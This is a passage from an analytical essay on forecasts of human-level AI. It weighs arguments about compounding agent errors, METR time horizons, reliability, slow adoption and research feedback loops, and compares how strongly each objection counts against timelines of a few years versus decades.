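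Real work probably involves both errors an agent can fix and errors it can't. An agent can rewrite a bad function but can't always restore a deleted file. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent version of the argument that errors compound, explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, so its conclusions don't apply directly to agents that test and revise their work.

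Toby Ord checked the formula against METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using minutes of human work in place of tokens. The paper's constant-failure model, described earlier, predicts longer 80% horizons than METR has measured.

Ord has since dropped his hypothesis. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes him as concluding that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. It also cites results by Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

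P(success) = e^(−(t / s)^κ)

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), t is the task's length, and s sets the scale. This is LeCun's formula when κ is 1, but if κ is lower, the failure rate falls as the task gets longer. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

| κ | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success on a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon |
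|---|---|---|
| 1 (LeCun's formula) | 0.32 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | 22% |

The ratio of about 0.2 in METR's first paper corresponds to a κ of 0.7, which is within Hamilton's range for models. LeCun's formula therefore underestimates how often models succeed at long tasks, although their success rates still fall faster than people's as tasks get longer.

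This doesn't prove that agents recover from their mistakes, because a mix of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve, as in the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that researchers would need repeated runs on the same tasks to tell the two explanations apart. The growth of horizons is a stronger reply, because even under LeCun's formula, the rise in METR's 50% horizon from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 means the error rate per minute of human work fell about 90-fold in less than three years.

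LeCun also has a broader objection that doesn't depend on the formula. *Yann LeCun's Insights on Large Language Models and Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he was still calling language models a diversion from real intelligence. He thinks language is only a fraction of human understanding, and that AI must also learn from sight, sound, touch and space. Patel points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. But they still learn by touching things and moving around, so this doesn't settle whether text is enough. If LeCun is right, the argument from the trend fails because the trend describes the wrong kind of system. Human-level AI could still arrive within decades through the approach he prefers.

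### Capability, reliability and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could be as important as electricity, which they consider a "normal" technology. They object to predicting economic effects directly from what a model can do, because those effects also depend on how consistently the model does it and whether people adopt it.

Reliability differs from accuracy. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, and another solves each task 80% of the time. Both score 80%, but a company could leave the first agent unsupervised on 80 kinds of task and the second on none. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring reliability separately because it has lagged behind accuracy. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly criticizes METR's chart, calling 50% success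 a low bar and noting the lack of data for 95% or 99%.

This part of their case counts against the third premise, since most jobs require more reliability than a benchmark does. On METR's tasks, however, 80% horizons are shorter than 50% horizons but have grown at a similar rate. OpenAI's data on real work suggest much slower growth in 80% horizons, which leaves more room for doubt.

Narayanan addresses the separate issue of slow adoption in his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?* He divides the process into four stages: developers improve the models, companies build products with them, early users try the products, and organizations rearrange their work around the technology. He says the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in software. He gives the example of factory owners who first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, which didn't work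 well. They gained much more once they rearranged the whole factory around power that could go wherever they needed it, which took 40 years.

Medicine has followed a similar pattern so far. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, said about a decade ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then, according to Prospect. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. The wider economy had also changed little by July 2026, according to *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*

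None of this contradicts the argument's conclusion if "human-level" refers to what AI can do, since a model could match skilled people for years before most employers reorganized around it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts the points about reliability and slow adoption but says that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

The best reply is that AI could speed up AI research itself. That feedback loop needs only a few companies to adopt the technology, and their researchers already use agents all day. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

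He and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into single events. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses how their essay became more popular after GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange, because one product is little evidence about a process that takes decades. The same caution applies when a new model impresses people.

### Decades or a few years

Most of these objections are much stronger against human-level AI by 2029 than against human-level AI by the 2040s.

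| Objection | Against "within a few years" | What it would take to count against "within decades" |
|---|---|---|
| Growth follows an S-curve | Weak, unless growth flattens almost at once | A ceiling below human level and no new method for decades |
| RL needs checkable tasks | Strong | Almost no transfer, and no way to learn from slow feedback |
| Models lack human ways of learning | Strong, unless AI research soon supplies them | No better learning method for decades |
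| Errors compound | Weak on measured tasks | Error rates that stop falling |
| Models are unreliable | Strong for unsupervised work | Reliability that stops improving |
| Adoption is slow | Strong for economic effects, but not for ability | A definition of human-level AI that requires wide use |

Researchers are more likely to find what is missing if they have more time. Suppose they have a 5% chance each year of discovering how to make models learn as efficiently as people. Their chance of success is 14% within three years and 64% within twenty. If human-level AI needs two independent discoveries, each with a 5% chance per year, the chances of making both are 2% and 41%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone can consistently dismiss forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and still take the possibility of it by the 2040s seriously.

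Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, comes close to this position. In 2025 he and Besiroglu gave an interview titled *AGI is still 30 years away*. His median for full automation is now 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI research will enter a runaway feedback loop within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

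Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what happens when better AI researchers have to work with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect many rounds of rapid improvement. Kokotajlo expects them, and thinks weaknesses such as inefficient learning would then disappear fairly quickly.

Compute can't keep growing at its recent pace far into the 2030s, so if finding the missing methods takes large experiments, the yearly chance of finding them could fall. The case for human-level AI in the 2040s therefore depends more on continued research than on the trend.
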